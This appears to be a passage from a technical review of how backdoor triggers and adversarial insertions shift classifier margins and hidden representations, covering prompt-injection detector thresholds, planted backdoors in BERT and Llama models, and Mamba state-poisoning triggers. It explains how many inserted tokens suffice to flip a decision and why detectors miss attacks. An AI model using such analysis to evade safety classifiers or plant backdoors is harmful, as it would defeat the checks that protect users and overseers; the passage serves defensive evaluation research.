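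Research on backdoor detection has used average margins. In *Odyssey*, Edraki, Karim and colleagues (2020) assembled 3,460 image classifiers, about half of them with planted triggers, to see whether tampering leaves a general trace. They defined the margin as the distance a clean image must move in pixel space before the classifier changes its answer. They approximated it by treating the network as linear around the image, stepping to the estimated boundary, and repeating until the label changed. They also measured models from a separate collection by NIST, the US standards institute.

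| Image set | Clean models | One target for all classes | A different target for each class | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | 5.73 | 3.44 | – | – |
| MNIST | 1.06 | 0.846 | 0.896 | 0.883 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.918 | 0.894 | 0.974 | 0.973 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.269 | 0.243 | 0.285 | 0.270 |

Models with a single target had average margins 3% to 40% lower than clean models across the three sets. When each class had its own target, the average was higher than in clean models on two of the sets. Edraki and colleagues suggest that the triggered images had smoothed the decision boundary during training. A low average margin is therefore an unreliable sign of tampering. These margins were also measured on images without a trigger, so we can't infer from them how far a trigger would shift an image's margin.

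### How many insertions a margin is worth

If each inserted token shifts the margin $m$ by $-\delta$ and the effects add, an attacker needs about $m/\delta$ tokens. Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, work out how large a $\delta$ an attacker can expect to find by chance. In any finite training set, some meaningless words happen to occur more often in one class, and the largest such imbalance grows with the size of the vocabulary.

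They prove this for Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that adds up one weight per word. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take a word that is equally common in both classes and makes up at most a share $p$ of all words. Its learned weight is the logarithm of the ratio between its observed frequencies in the two classes. Ideally this would be zero, but chance gives it an approximately normal distribution with a standard deviation of at least $\sigma(p) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)}$, where $D$ is the number of words in the training data. (The paper introduces $D$ as the number of texts, but the proof uses it as the number of words.)
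2. Among $V$ such words, the largest weight exceeds $\sigma(p)\,\Phi^{-1}(\rho^{1/V})$ with probability of at least $1-\rho$. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.
3. In a text of $L$ words, let a share $r$ carry real information about the class, each adding at most $\eta$ to the correct side. The margin is then at most $rL\eta$.

Dividing the margin by the largest weight gives the number of insertions that is enough to flip the decision:

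$$T \leq \left\lceil \frac{rL\eta}{\sigma(p)\,\Phi^{-1}(\rho^{1/V})} \right\rceil$$

Suppose the training data has a million words, and each meaningless word makes up at most one in 10,000 of them. Then $\sigma(p)$ is about 0.1. With 10,000 meaningless words to choose from, the attacker has a 95% chance of finding one with a weight above 0.34. A text with four informative words worth 0.5 each has a margin of 2.0, so six insertions are enough to flip its classification. With only 100 words to choose from, it would take 11. The amount of training data matters more than the size of the vocabulary. With a quarter of the data, $\sigma(p)$ doubles and three insertions are enough.

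The attacker can choose from many words with large weights. Kuleshov and colleagues give a lower bound of $V(1 - \Phi(\gamma/\sigma(p)))$ on the expected number of words whose weight exceeds a chosen level $\gamma$. In the example, about 230 of the 10,000 meaningless words have a weight above 0.2.

The assumptions are strong. The normal approximation is poor for words that occur only a few times, and these have the most extreme weights. The proof treats the weights of different words as independent and assumes that the $T$ best words are all about as strong as the best one. Repeating the best word would make this last assumption unnecessary, but only in a classifier that counts repeats. For neural networks, the paper simply assumes that a word with a lopsided frequency raises the wrong class's score by at least $\gamma$.

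Its experiments support that assumption only indirectly, because they replace words instead of inserting them. Swapping about 10% of the words in Yelp reviews for near-synonyms cut a recurrent network's accuracy from 94.7% to 33.2%, while random changes left it at 94.5%.

The formula also gives an upper limit on the work an attacker needs to do. It can show that a classifier is easy to attack, but a large $T$ doesn't show that the classifier is safe, because a trigger found by deliberate search may be far stronger than a word found by chance. A defender needs a lower limit, which requires proving a cap on the shift any token can cause, for example by limiting the share of hidden dimensions a token affects.

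### The threshold is a choice

Suppose the three texts in the first example are spam, and the classifier flags anything that scores above the threshold. If the developer lowers the threshold by 0.25, the margins rise to 2.25, 1.45 and 0.55. The same trigger now flips none of the texts and leaves text C with a margin of 0.05, the same as with the defence, even though the classifier is no more robust. Lowering the threshold also shrinks every margin for ordinary mail by 0.25, so the filter will block more of it.

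A comparison of margins is therefore only fair at equal false positive rates. To get a rate of $\alpha$, the developer scores a set of harmless texts $C$ and places the threshold so that a share $\alpha$ of them lies above it. In the notation of Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, this is a quantile of the harmless scores:

$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{s(x) : x \in C\}\big)$$

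The false positive rate usually has to be very low. *PromptShield* (2025) points out that harmless messages often far outnumber prompt injections. If 1,000 messages in a million are attacks, a 1% rate produces 9,990 false alarms, about ten for every attack.

A threshold that flags the right share of one set of harmless texts can be badly wrong on another. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to flag 5% of harmless prompts, using 200 prompts from a curated instruction collection. On prompts from real users, one detector, which compares a prompt's hidden vectors with those of known examples, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts, depending on the language model it ran on. With a sample of 200, sampling error would typically move a 5% rate by only a percentage point or two, so most of the excess must come from the difference between the two kinds of prompt.

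Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, found the same problem in detectors that developers can download and use as they are. He set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. At that threshold, one detector, ProtectAI-v2, flagged 40% of harmless emails and tables, and 46% of harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks. It still missed 65% to 69% of the attacks that Biswas hid in the same kind of emails and tables, so most of those attacks had negative margins.

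Thresholds can also be too high. Biswas used a general language model as a detector and measured its AUROC, the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless text. On attacks that change what a model does without adding harmful content, the AUROC was 0.909, yet at the preset threshold the detector missed 80.5% of the attacks. It flagged only 0.1% of the harmless texts, so the threshold could have been lower. Biswas calls this purely a calibration failure, but that may be too generous, because even with an AUROC of 0.909 there may be no threshold that catches most attacks at a 1% false positive rate.

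### An experiment that raised detection and spoiled the threshold

In January 2026, Tomer Wetzler of Zenity Labs described an attempt to train a detector to resist displacement, the movement that an edit causes in the model's hidden vectors. His post, *Moving The Decision Boundary of LLM Safety Classifiers*, is a vendor report without peer review. Wetzler ran Prompt Guard 2 on a set of attacks and separated the ones it caught from the ones it missed. He then trained the model to move the hidden vectors of the missed attacks closer to those of the caught ones.

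The original model caught about 30% of the attacks in a public collection of 208,095. After training, according to the post, the model detected 99.2% of attacks of the same kind and caught 1,826 of 1,841 previously missed attacks. That second result is also 99.2%, so the reported detection rate probably covers only attacks that the original model had missed. If so, the 30% and the 99.2% have different denominators.

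On other datasets, the retrained model had the highest AUROC of those compared, but it began giving harmless texts extremely high scores. ProtectAI's detector did better at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The post gives no figures for these comparisons. Harmless texts probably scored so high because the training, as described, used only attacks and so did not teach the model to keep their scores low.

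Zenity Labs attributes the result to poor calibration, and *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) likewise links weak detection at strict false positive limits to poorly calibrated scores. This explanation is incomplete because detection at a fixed false positive rate depends only on the order of the scores (unless they are so close to 1 that rounding makes them equal). Temperature scaling keeps that order, so it can't improve detection at that rate. When Lan and colleagues rescaled Prompt Guard 2, its calibration error fell from 0.821 to 0.571, but its detection rate at 1% false positives stayed at 1.2%. Attacks made up 88% of their artificially mixed test set, so these figures may not hold elsewhere.

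A detector can have a high AUROC and still rank the highest-scoring texts badly. If 990 of 1,000 harmless texts score below every attack and the other 10 score above every attack, the AUROC is 0.99, but the detector catches no attacks at any false positive rate below 1%. A milder version of this would explain what Wetzler saw.

Poor calibration is also common without this kind of training. In the peer-reviewed paper *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy in nine models that screen chatbot traffic. When screening prompts, even the best model had an average gap of 14.4 percentage points. On prompts built to defeat safety filters, the same model's gap was 34.9 points, although its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, was a strong 92.8%.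 Without before-and-after figures from Zenity Labs, we can't tell how much of the problem the new training caused.

A tester who measures margins after such training has to set the threshold again. Suppose the training raises every attack's score by 3, but the score that only 0.1% of harmless texts exceed rises by 4. At the old threshold, every attack's margin is 3 higher. Restoring the 0.1% false positive rate requires raising the threshold by 4, which leaves every margin 1 lower than before training, so a trigger that causes the same shift as before will flip more decisions.

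## How much of the hidden representation does a trigger change?

A classifier calculates its score from a hidden vector of several hundred numbers, so a trigger can move the score only by changing some of them. One way to judge a defence is to count how many the trigger still changes. However, a defence that lets a trigger change only 5% of the numbers may be worse than one that lets it change 80%, and both percentages depend heavily on how the tester counts.

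### What counts as an affected dimension

Let $h(x)$ be the hidden vector of text $x$ at a chosen layer, with $d$ coordinates. The share of hidden dimensions affected is

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{d}\,\big|\{k : |h_k(T(x)) - h_k(x)| > \varepsilon_k\}\big|$$

where $\varepsilon_k$ is the tolerance for coordinate $k$. If a trigger changes 96 of BERT's 768 coordinates by more than the tolerance, the share is 12.5%.

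How much a trigger changes the hidden representation depends on the layer. At the embedding layer, the real words keep their rows of the embedding table, so a trigger changes only their positions. After one attention layer, nearly every coordinate of nearly every token has changed at least slightly. Later layers can enlarge the change or cancel it. In *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) planted triggers in BERT before it was fine-tuned, then tried to repair the model by giving new random weights to the pooler, a small layer between the summary token's vector and the decision layer. On film reviews, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 58% for one label and from 93% to 7% for the other. The share of the representation that the trigger changed below the pooler would probably have stayed about the same, because the repair left the weights there alone. For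 predicting decisions, it is best to measure the change in the vector that enters the decision layer.

The tester also has to decide which vectors to compare. An inserted token moves every later token along by one position, so a token inserted before the ninth makes the ninth token the tenth. In BERT, this shift alone changes a token's vector somewhat, whatever the inserted token is. The summary token is easier to compare because it stays at the front.

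If the classifier averages its token vectors, the share of coordinates affected also depends on the length of the text. If a nine-token text averages 0.2 on some coordinate, inserting a trigger with a value of 2.2 there raises the average to 0.4, even if no other token's vector changes. In a 99-token text with the same initial average, the trigger raises it by only 0.02. With a tolerance of 0.1, the coordinate counts as affected in the short text but not in the long one.

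The share of coordinates counted as changed depends heavily on the tolerance. If a trigger changes eight coordinates by 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.15, 0.3 and 0.9, the share is 100% at a tolerance of 0.01, 50% at 0.1 and 12.5% at 0.5. A single tolerance for all coordinates is also a poor choice when some normally vary much more than others.

The benign insertion control offers a better way to set the threshold $\varepsilon_k$. The tester inserts many harmless tokens, records how far each coordinate moves, and sets $\varepsilon_k$ at the 95th percentile of those movements. A harmless token then affects 5% of the dimensions on average, or about 38 of 768, which gives a baseline for the trigger's share. Because coordinates tend to move together, one harmless token might affect 20% of them and several others almost none, so the tester should again rank the trigger's share among those of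 the harmless tokens.

If the tolerance is set separately for each model, the share can fail to reflect a defence's effect. A defence that halves the movement caused by every token also halves the tolerances, so the share stays the same even though the trigger now moves the score half as far. A fixed tolerance avoids this problem, but the share then changes when a developer rescales the hidden vectors, even if every decision stays the same. The distance to the decision surface also changes with such rescaling.

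### Three triggers in eight dimensions

Even with a sensible tolerance, the share can rank triggers in the wrong order. One example uses a linear classifier with eight hidden dimensions, each with a weight of 0.5, a text with a margin of 1.5, and a tolerance of 0.05. A change $\Delta h$ in the hidden vector shifts the score by $w \cdot \Delta h$.

| Trigger | Change in the hidden vector | Share | Margin shift | New margin |
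|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One dimension by 4.0, against the decision | 12.5% | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| B | All eight by 0.1, against the decision | 100% | −0.4 | 1.1 |
| C | Four by 1.0 in favour, four by 1.0 against | 100% | 0 | 1.5 |

Trigger A changes the smallest share of the hidden representation, but it is the only trigger that flips the classifier's decision. A defence that made trigger B act like trigger A would cut the share B changes by seven eighths and make the attack succeed.

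The share also depends on the coordinates in which the model stores its vectors. If we apply the same rotation to every hidden vector and to the weights, every text keeps its score, because $w \cdot h$ is unchanged. One such rotation spreads A's change evenly, so that 4.0 in one dimension becomes $4.0/\sqrt{8} \approx 1.41$ in all eight. It also combines the eight weights of 0.5 into a single weight of $0.5\sqrt{8} \approx 1.41$ on the first dimension, with zeros elsewhere. A still shifts the margin by −1.41 × 1.41 = −2.0, but its share is now 100%. The same rotation turns B's eight changes into one change of 0.28 and C's into one of 2.83, so both of their shares fall to 12.5%. The rotation therefore reverses the ranking without changing the classifier's behaviour.

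How much a count of changed coordinates means depends on where the tester measures. Inside the feed-forward network in each transformer layer, a nonlinear function acts on every coordinate separately, so each coordinate has its own role and a rotation would change what the network computes. But a model could store the same information in rotated form in the vectors that pass between layers if its weights were rotated to match, apart from a normalisation step that scales each coordinate. Most testers measure these vectors, where the count means the least.

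The length of the change, $\lVert \Delta h \rVert$, doesn't depend on rotation. It is 4.0 for A, 2.83 for C and 0.28 for B. The harmful trigger, A, therefore ranks first, but C, which has no effect, scores ten times as high as B, which uses up a quarter of the margin. For a linear decision layer, only the part of the change along $w$ matters, and that part is the margin shift. Measuring the rest of the hidden vector can still help explain how a trigger works, and it can be done on a pretrained model that doesn't have a decision layer yet.

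### Direction and distance

Many researchers use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the hidden vectors with and without the trigger. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths. Rotating both vectors together doesn't change it, but a few large coordinates can dominate it. In the example, the text has a margin of 1.5 if its value is 0.375 in each of the eight dimensions and the threshold is zero. If we add a ninth dimension that is always 50 and has no weight in the decision, trigger A still flips the decision, but the cosine similarity between the two vectors is 0.997.

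Another approach is to test whether two triggers push the hidden vector in similar directions. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, use it to evaluate a defence for instruction-tuned language models, which write answers instead of choosing a class. The defence adds four of the developer's own triggers to the training data, each paired with a string of random words. Training is meant to merge these with any trigger an attacker has planted, so that a second round of training can remove them all together.

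To check the merging, they recorded the last-layer hidden vector at the end of each of 218 instructions, with and without a trigger. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to fit a plane to the shifts that the attacker's trigger caused. With $P$ as the projection onto that plane, the overlap of a defensive trigger's shift $\Delta_{\text{def}}$ is

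$$r(x) = \frac{\lVert P\,\Delta_{\text{def}}(x)\rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta_{\text{def}}(x)\rVert^2}$$

A shift of (3, 4, 12) has a squared length of 169. The plane of the first two coordinates contains 25 of that, so the overlap is 25/169, or about 0.15.

The model, Llama 2 7B, has 4,096 hidden dimensions, so a random plane would contain about 2/4,096, or 0.05%, of any shift. When the attacker planted a rare token, the overlap was 42.6% for a backdoor that produced abusive answers and 46.7% for one that produced refusals. Both are about 900 times the random level, which looks like strong evidence that the triggers had merged.

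The benign control looks very different. Kim and Lee replaced the attacker's token with a made-up four-letter string that the model had not been trained on, and measured how much that string's shift overlapped with the same plane.

| Attacker's trigger | Backdoor | Defensive trigger | Harmless edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token | Abuse | 0.426 | 0.465 |
| Rare token | Refusal | 0.467 | 0.438 |
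| Fixed sentence | Abuse | 0.240 | 0.261 |
| Fixed sentence | Refusal | 0.377 | 0.349 |
| Sentence pattern | Abuse | 0.292 | 0.162 |
| Sentence pattern | Refusal | 0.389 | 0.135 |

For the rare token and the fixed sentence, the harmless edit overlapped with the attacker's plane about as much as the defensive trigger did. The two differed clearly only for triggers that rewrite the text, such as a sentence pattern. Kim and Lee accept that the control supports their explanation mainly in those cases. A random plane is much too easy a baseline, because any insertion seems to push this model's hidden vectors in a few common directions.

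The overlap measures direction and ignores size, so the harmless string may have caused a much smaller shift than the trigger. The string may also not have been entirely harmless, because the model had just learned to react to five strange strings and a sixth could have set off part of the same reaction. In a separate test on a smaller model, raising the number of defensive triggers from four to six increased the rare-token attack's success rate from 0% to 78.9%. Kim and Lee suggest that the model had learned to respond to anything unusual. A common word would have been a useful second control.

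They also report the angle between the attacker's plane and the defender's, which is harder to interpret because it is the smallest angle between any direction in one plane and any direction in the other. Two planes that share a single line therefore have an angle of zero, however much they differ otherwise. For the abuse backdoor with a rare token, the angle was 27° and the average overlap in the two directions was 0.44. For the refusal backdoor with a paraphrasing trigger, the angle was 28° but the overlap was only 0.23.

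A third option is to measure how far a hidden vector lies from those of texts that the model classifies correctly. Yang and Liu (2022), in *On Robust Prefix-Tuning for Text Classification*, build a defence on this distance. They start from prefix-tuning, which leaves a language model's weights alone and trains a short series of vectors that go in front of the text at every layer. Their defence works as follows:

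1. Collect the hidden vectors of correctly classified training texts at the position where the model gives its answer, in the bottom three of GPT-2 medium's 24 layers.
2. For each layer, find the few directions that account for most of the variation among these vectors. They define a flat surface, and $Q$ is the projection onto it.
3. For each new batch of texts, with hidden vectors $H$, adjust the prefix to reduce $\lVert H(I - Q)\rVert$, the part of the vectors that lies off the surface.

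Under triggers found by Wallace and colleagues' method, accuracy rose from 5.05% to 85.72% on film reviews and from 52.20% to 76.47% on news, and accuracy on clean text didn't fall. The distance captures something important about those triggers.

A text at distance zero can still be misclassified, though, because the surface is based on correctly classified texts from every class. A trigger that gave a negative review the same hidden vector as an ordinary positive one would leave it on the surface and still flip the decision. Yang and Liu also describe subtracting the batch's average vector before measuring the distance. If every text in a batch contains the same trigger, the subtraction removes whatever part of the shift the texts share, which may be most of it. Principal component analysis normally includes the same subtraction, so a tester who applies the analysis to a trigger's shifts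 should leave that step out.

### Attention to the trigger

A trigger in a transformer reaches the other tokens through attention, so a tester can measure how much attention weight it receives. Each layer has several attention heads, which calculate their weights separately. For one head and a text of $n$ tokens, the share of tokens that give their largest weight to the trigger $t$ is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_j a_{ij} = t\big]$$

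Kim and Lee took this measure from earlier work on tampered BERT models and counted an attention head as poisoned when the share exceeded a set level. They compared attention before and after applying their defence to models with a planted refusal backdoor and a rare-token trigger.

| Model | Attention weight on the trigger, before | After | Attack success rate, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
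| Llama 2 7B | 0.37 | 0.28 | 87.6% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.48 | 0.43 | 42.2% | 0% |

They conclude that the defence suppresses attention to the trigger, so the model can ignore it. The measurements don't fit this explanation very well. Although the attack almost stopped working, the trigger kept about three quarters of its attention weight in one model and nine tenths in the other, and about 20% of the heads still met the criterion for poisoning.

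The attention formula suggests a better explanation. In the toy attention layer from the first section, the trigger contributed its weight of 0.5 multiplied by its content of −1.6. If training changes the content to +0.8, the average of the real words, the trigger keeps its weight but no longer changes the result. Something similar may have happened here, in which case the remaining attention is harmless.

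Part of the backdoor may also survive, and a different input could set it off again. Neither the success rate for one trigger nor the attention weight is enough to tell whether it has survived. A rare token may receive a lot of attention in an untampered model too, so the tester would at least need to compare the trigger's weight with that of a harmless rare token in the same position.

### Weighting each change by its effect on the score

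The count of affected dimensions doesn't reflect how much each one matters to the decision. A simple improvement is to multiply each coordinate's change by its weight in the decision layer, which gives that coordinate's contribution to the margin shift. In the eight-dimensional example, A makes one contribution of −2.0, B makes eight of −0.05, and C makes four of +0.5 and four of −0.5. The contributions add up to the total shift, so the tester can see which coordinates cause it.

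Coordinates deeper in the network have no such weights, so a tester can only average each neuron's change over many texts. Neurons that are inactive on clean text but active with the trigger may be responsible for its effect. When Zhang, Xiao and colleagues removed neurons that were inactive on clean text and fine-tuned the model again, the success rates on film reviews fell from 100% and 93% to 8.7% and 12.5%, and clean accuracy fell by about one point. They tried removing between 10% and 60% of the neurons and kept the best setting for each dataset. On a dataset of offensive posts, one of the two success rates was still 44.6%.

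Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that rewrites a hidden vector as a sum of a few active features, chosen from a very large set. Each feature has a strength $z_i$ and a fixed direction $u_i$ in the hidden space. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, use such features to trace planted triggers in language models that they had fine-tuned as classifiers. A feature's contribution to the gap between the target label's logit and the correct label's is

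$$z_i\,(u_i \cdot q)$$

where $q$ is the direction in the hidden space that raises the target's logit relative to the correct label's.

The comparison covers four conditions, with a clean model and a tampered one each given the same texts with and without the trigger. For a phrase used as a trigger against a news classifier, the logit gap moved a total of 18.7 towards the target. The trigger alone, on the clean model, accounted for 0.5 of this, and the tampered weights alone, on clean text, for less than 0.05. The other 18.2 appeared only when the tampered model was given text containing the trigger.

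The features behind such shifts followed four patterns. The table gives one example of each, with its average strength in the four situations and its contribution to the shift.

| Pattern | Clean model, clean text | Clean model, trigger | Tampered model, clean text | Tampered model, trigger | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 | 4.34 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 5.47 |
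| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 | 3.22 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 0.73 |

The largest contribution comes from a feature that the trigger switches off. A search for neurons that are inactive on clean text would miss this feature because it is strongly active on clean text.

Attacks that relabel the tampered training texts relied mostly on interaction features, which only the trigger activates. These made up 27 to 35 of the 60 features with the largest contributions. Attacks that keep the original labels and add the trigger only to texts of the target class had 10 to 16 interaction features and 23 to 26 mixed features, which also help classify ordinary text. On the news data, a rare-token trigger succeeded 100% of the time with the first method and 97.9% with the second, although the number of interaction features dropped from 35 to 10. The number of interaction features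 therefore poorly predicts how often an attack succeeds.

Zeng and colleagues also reset suspicious features to the values they have in a clean model. This cut the success rates of those two attacks to 0.6% and 1.7%, with no loss of clean accuracy, which is good evidence that the backdoor depends on those features. It doesn't confirm the ranking by contribution, because they chose the features to reset by looking for unusual strengths and ignored the logits. They also reported the lowest success rate they could reach with little loss of accuracy, so someone who didn't know the trigger might not get it as low.

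Rotating $u_i$ and $q$ together leaves their product unchanged, so the contributions don't depend on the model's coordinates. They still depend on the autoencoder, because one trained separately would have different features and might split a single feature into several. The formula also treats each feature as if it acted directly on the logits, leaving out anything later layers do with it.

### The same hidden vector with different labels

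The backdoors that Zhang, Xiao and colleagues planted show how little a large change in the representation can reveal about the decision. They trained a pretrained model so that a trigger $t$ would replace the output vector of any text with a fixed vector $v_t$:

$$h(T(x)) \approx v_t \quad \text{for every } x$$

The attackers didn't need to know what the model would later classify. Other users would add a decision layer and fine-tune the model, but fine-tuning would preserve most of the trigger's effect as long as the trigger was rare enough. Averaged over five fine-tuning runs of BERT on film reviews, the best trigger for each label succeeded on 100% of texts for the positive label and 93% for the negative one.

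The label a given trigger produced changed from run to run. The decision layer starts from random weights, and the trigger's label depends on whether $w \cdot v_t + b$ falls above or below the threshold. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues planted six triggers with widely separated vectors so that both labels would probably appear. If each trigger's label were an independent coin toss, all six would produce the same label in only one run out of 32.

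In each of these runs, the trigger replaces nearly the whole output vector, so the share would be close to 100% at any reasonable tolerance. The share doesn't indicate which label the trigger will produce. It also doesn't predict the number of flips, because texts that already have the trigger's label keep it even though their hidden vectors change completely.

A better test for this kind of backdoor compares the hidden vectors of different texts after the same trigger is inserted. Unrelated texts normally have different hidden vectors. If the token makes them nearly identical, it has displaced the model's representation of each text, regardless of the predicted label. The test works on a pretrained model without a decision layer, and inserting harmless tokens provides the baseline.

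### Erasing the earlier text

Some models are vulnerable to a similar effect without any tampering. Mamba is a type of language model that reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of it in a hidden state, instead of attending back to earlier tokens. In *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) study short triggers that overwrite this state. They test the models on answering questions about a text, so none of their results are classifier flip rates in the usual sense. In simplified form, the state after token $t$ is

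$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$$

where $x_t$ represents the new token and the matrices $A_t$ and $B_t$ depend on it. If every token in a trigger shrinks the old state to at most a fraction $\rho$ of its size, then after $L$ tokens at most $\rho^L$ of it remains. With $\rho = 0.4$, one token leaves 40% and six tokens leave 0.4%. The last token's own contribution hasn't shrunk at all, so it can dominate the state.

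Le Mercier and colleagues searched for six-token triggers and compared two states in the model's first layer: the state after a text followed by the trigger, and the state after the trigger alone. For the best trigger, the cosine similarity was 0.997. A high similarity is bad here because it means the text before the trigger hardly affects the state. If the two states instead come from a text with and without the trigger, a high similarity is usually good, so anyone reporting a similarity has to name the two vectors compared.

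A cosine of 0.997 corresponds to an angle of about 4.4°, so the part of the state perpendicular to the trigger's own state is still about 8% as long as the whole. Later blocks might be able to use that part. Every token also shrinks the old state to some degree, so 0.997 is hard to judge without the same figure for six harmless tokens.

The effect on answers was large, but Le Mercier and colleagues measured it with different triggers, which they wrote by hand in ordinary language. Without a trigger, Mamba scored 0.242 on true-or-false questions about scientific abstracts, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The seven triggers lowered its score to about 0.09 on average. SmolLM3, a transformer of similar size, scored 1.0 without a trigger and at least 0.98 with every trigger. The models differ in more than their architecture, as their scores without a trigger show. The link between an overwritten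 first block and wrong answers is therefore plausible but indirect. The size of the activations in a narrow band of Mamba's blocks matched its failures better than any other internal measurement, so a tester who looked only at the first block could miss the most informative layers.

### Changes that no token can cause

A tester can also change the hidden vectors directly instead of searching for tokens that would produce the change. This is much easier because the vectors are continuous and the tester can follow the model's gradients. It also gives an attacker far more power than real tokens do. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured this difference in a text-generating model with 70 million parameters and 512 hidden dimensions.

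One experiment measured how many of a model's next output tokens an attacker could dictate exactly, with a 50% success rate. Changing one input token's vector just after the embedding table was enough to dictate about 24 output tokens. Replacing an input token with another real token gave control of only about 0.12 output tokens, roughly 1/200 as many, so dictating a single output token took about eight replacements.

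Fort explains the difference by counting bits. A vector of 512 numbers with 16 bits each contains 8,192 bits, whereas a choice among 50,304 tokens amounts to 15.6 bits. If control were proportional to bits, changing the vector would be about 525 times as powerful as replacing the token. This estimate is off from the measured ratio by a factor of 2.6, which is fairly good for such a simple argument. Fort searched for replacement tokens one position at a time, and a better search might find stronger combinations and narrow the gap.

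In a larger model, Fort controlled only a random fraction of the vector's coordinates, and the number of tokens he could dictate fell in proportion. The fraction matters in this setting because attackers can set each coordinate they control to any value.

A trigger that changes only a small share of the hidden representation can still flip the decision of a classifier with two classes. Flipping a decision takes only one bit of output, while dictating a token takes about 16. At the rate Fort measured for the small model, about 22 bits of input per bit of output, changing fewer than two coordinates would be enough. This extrapolates far below the smallest fraction he tested, an eighth of the coordinates, but it agrees with trigger A in the eight-dimensional example, which needed only one. Neither his experiments nor that example limited the size of the changes.

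Every real token corresponds to one of the vectors that an attacker with direct access could choose, so if no change to the vector at a given position can flip the decision, no token at that position can either. But even if changing the vector directly does flip the decision, there may be no token in the vocabulary that has the same effect.

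## When do a small affected share and a wide margin prove that a trigger cannot work?

The share of hidden dimensions that a trigger affects can't predict a decision by itself. It can become part of a proof if we also know how far each dimension can move and how much weight the decision layer gives it. Take a classifier with the score $s = w \cdot h + b$. If an insertion can change at most $k$ coordinates of $h$, each by at most $B$, and no weight is larger than $W$ in size, then

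$$|\Delta s| = \Big|\sum_{i \in A} w_i\,\Delta h_i\Big| \ \leq\ \sum_{i \in A} |w_i|\,|\Delta h_i| \ \leq\ kWB$$

where $A$ is the set of changed coordinates. If $kWB$ is smaller than the margin, the decision cannot change. With $d$ dimensions and an affected share $S$, $k$ is simply $Sd$.

The eight-dimension classifier from the previous section has a margin of 1.5 and weights of 0.5. Let $B$ be 1. An insertion that can change only two dimensions moves the score by at most 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1.0, so it cannot flip the decision. If it can change four, the limit is 2.0, which exceeds the margin, so the bound does not rule out a flip.

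A classifier may withstand a trigger even when the proof fails. Trigger C in that example has a limit of 8 × 0.5 × 1 = 4.0, yet it left the score unchanged. A small $k$ alone doesn't prove that a trigger cannot work, since trigger A flipped the decision through a single dimension.

### Observed shares and guaranteed limits

The proof requires values of $k$ and $B$ that hold for every possible insertion, and testing cannot supply them. If a tester tries 1,000 triggers and the most that any of them changes is two of the eight dimensions, we know only that $k$ is at least 2, but the proof needs an upper limit on $k$. An attacker will look for a trigger that changes more dimensions, and the 1,001st might change four.

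A guaranteed limit has to come from the way the classifier is built. *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Metzen and Yatsura, 2021) defines such a limit for attacks that paste a small patch over part of an image. For a patch at location $l$, the set $R(l)$ contains every output position that could change under some combination of image, patch content and network weights. A developer can work out this set from the architecture before training starts.

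### Adding up local evidence

Metzen and Yatsura's classifier, BagCert, keeps $R(l)$ small by giving each output a small receptive field, the part of the image that can influence it. It works as follows:

1. At every position, the network looks at a small square of pixels and votes yes or no for each class.
2. The classifier adds up the votes and picks the class with the most.
3. To certify an image, the method goes through every place where a patch could go and assumes that every position within its reach votes against the correct class. If the correct class still wins each time, no patch of that size can change the decision.

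The best version for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel images, has a receptive field of 7 × 7 pixels. A 5 × 5 patch can therefore affect at most 11 × 11 = 121 of the 1,024 positions, or 11.8%. Because each position casts yes-or-no votes, it can change the difference between two classes by at most 2, from +1 to −1. Without such a limit, one position with an enormous score could outweigh all the rest. Clipped BagNet, a similar design, clips the scores. *PatchGuard* (2020) instead masks suspicious features, so an attacker must choose between features conspicuous enough to be masked and features too weak to matter.

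In a small example from Metzen and Yatsura, the correct class leads by five votes and the patch can reach three positions. Here $kWB$ is 3 × 1 × 2 = 6, more than the lead, so the simple bound fails. But those three positions contribute only one vote to the lead and the others contribute four, so the correct class still leads by one if all three vote against it. Checking the actual votes raised certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier provably gets right under attack, by about three points on CIFAR-10. BagCert reached a certified accuracy of 60% there, with a clean accuracy of 86%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, its certified accuracy was only 22.9% against patches covering 2% of the image.

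Text needs a slightly different calculation, because an insertion adds material instead of covering it. Imagine a classifier that looks at every run of $q$ consecutive tokens, ignores where the run stands in the text, and gives it a vote between −1 and +1. Inserting $L$ adjacent tokens breaks up $q-1$ existing runs and creates $L+q-1$ new ones. In the worst case, every lost run had voted for the correct answer and every new one votes against it, so the lead falls by

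$$(q-1) + (L+q-1) = L + 2(q-1)$$

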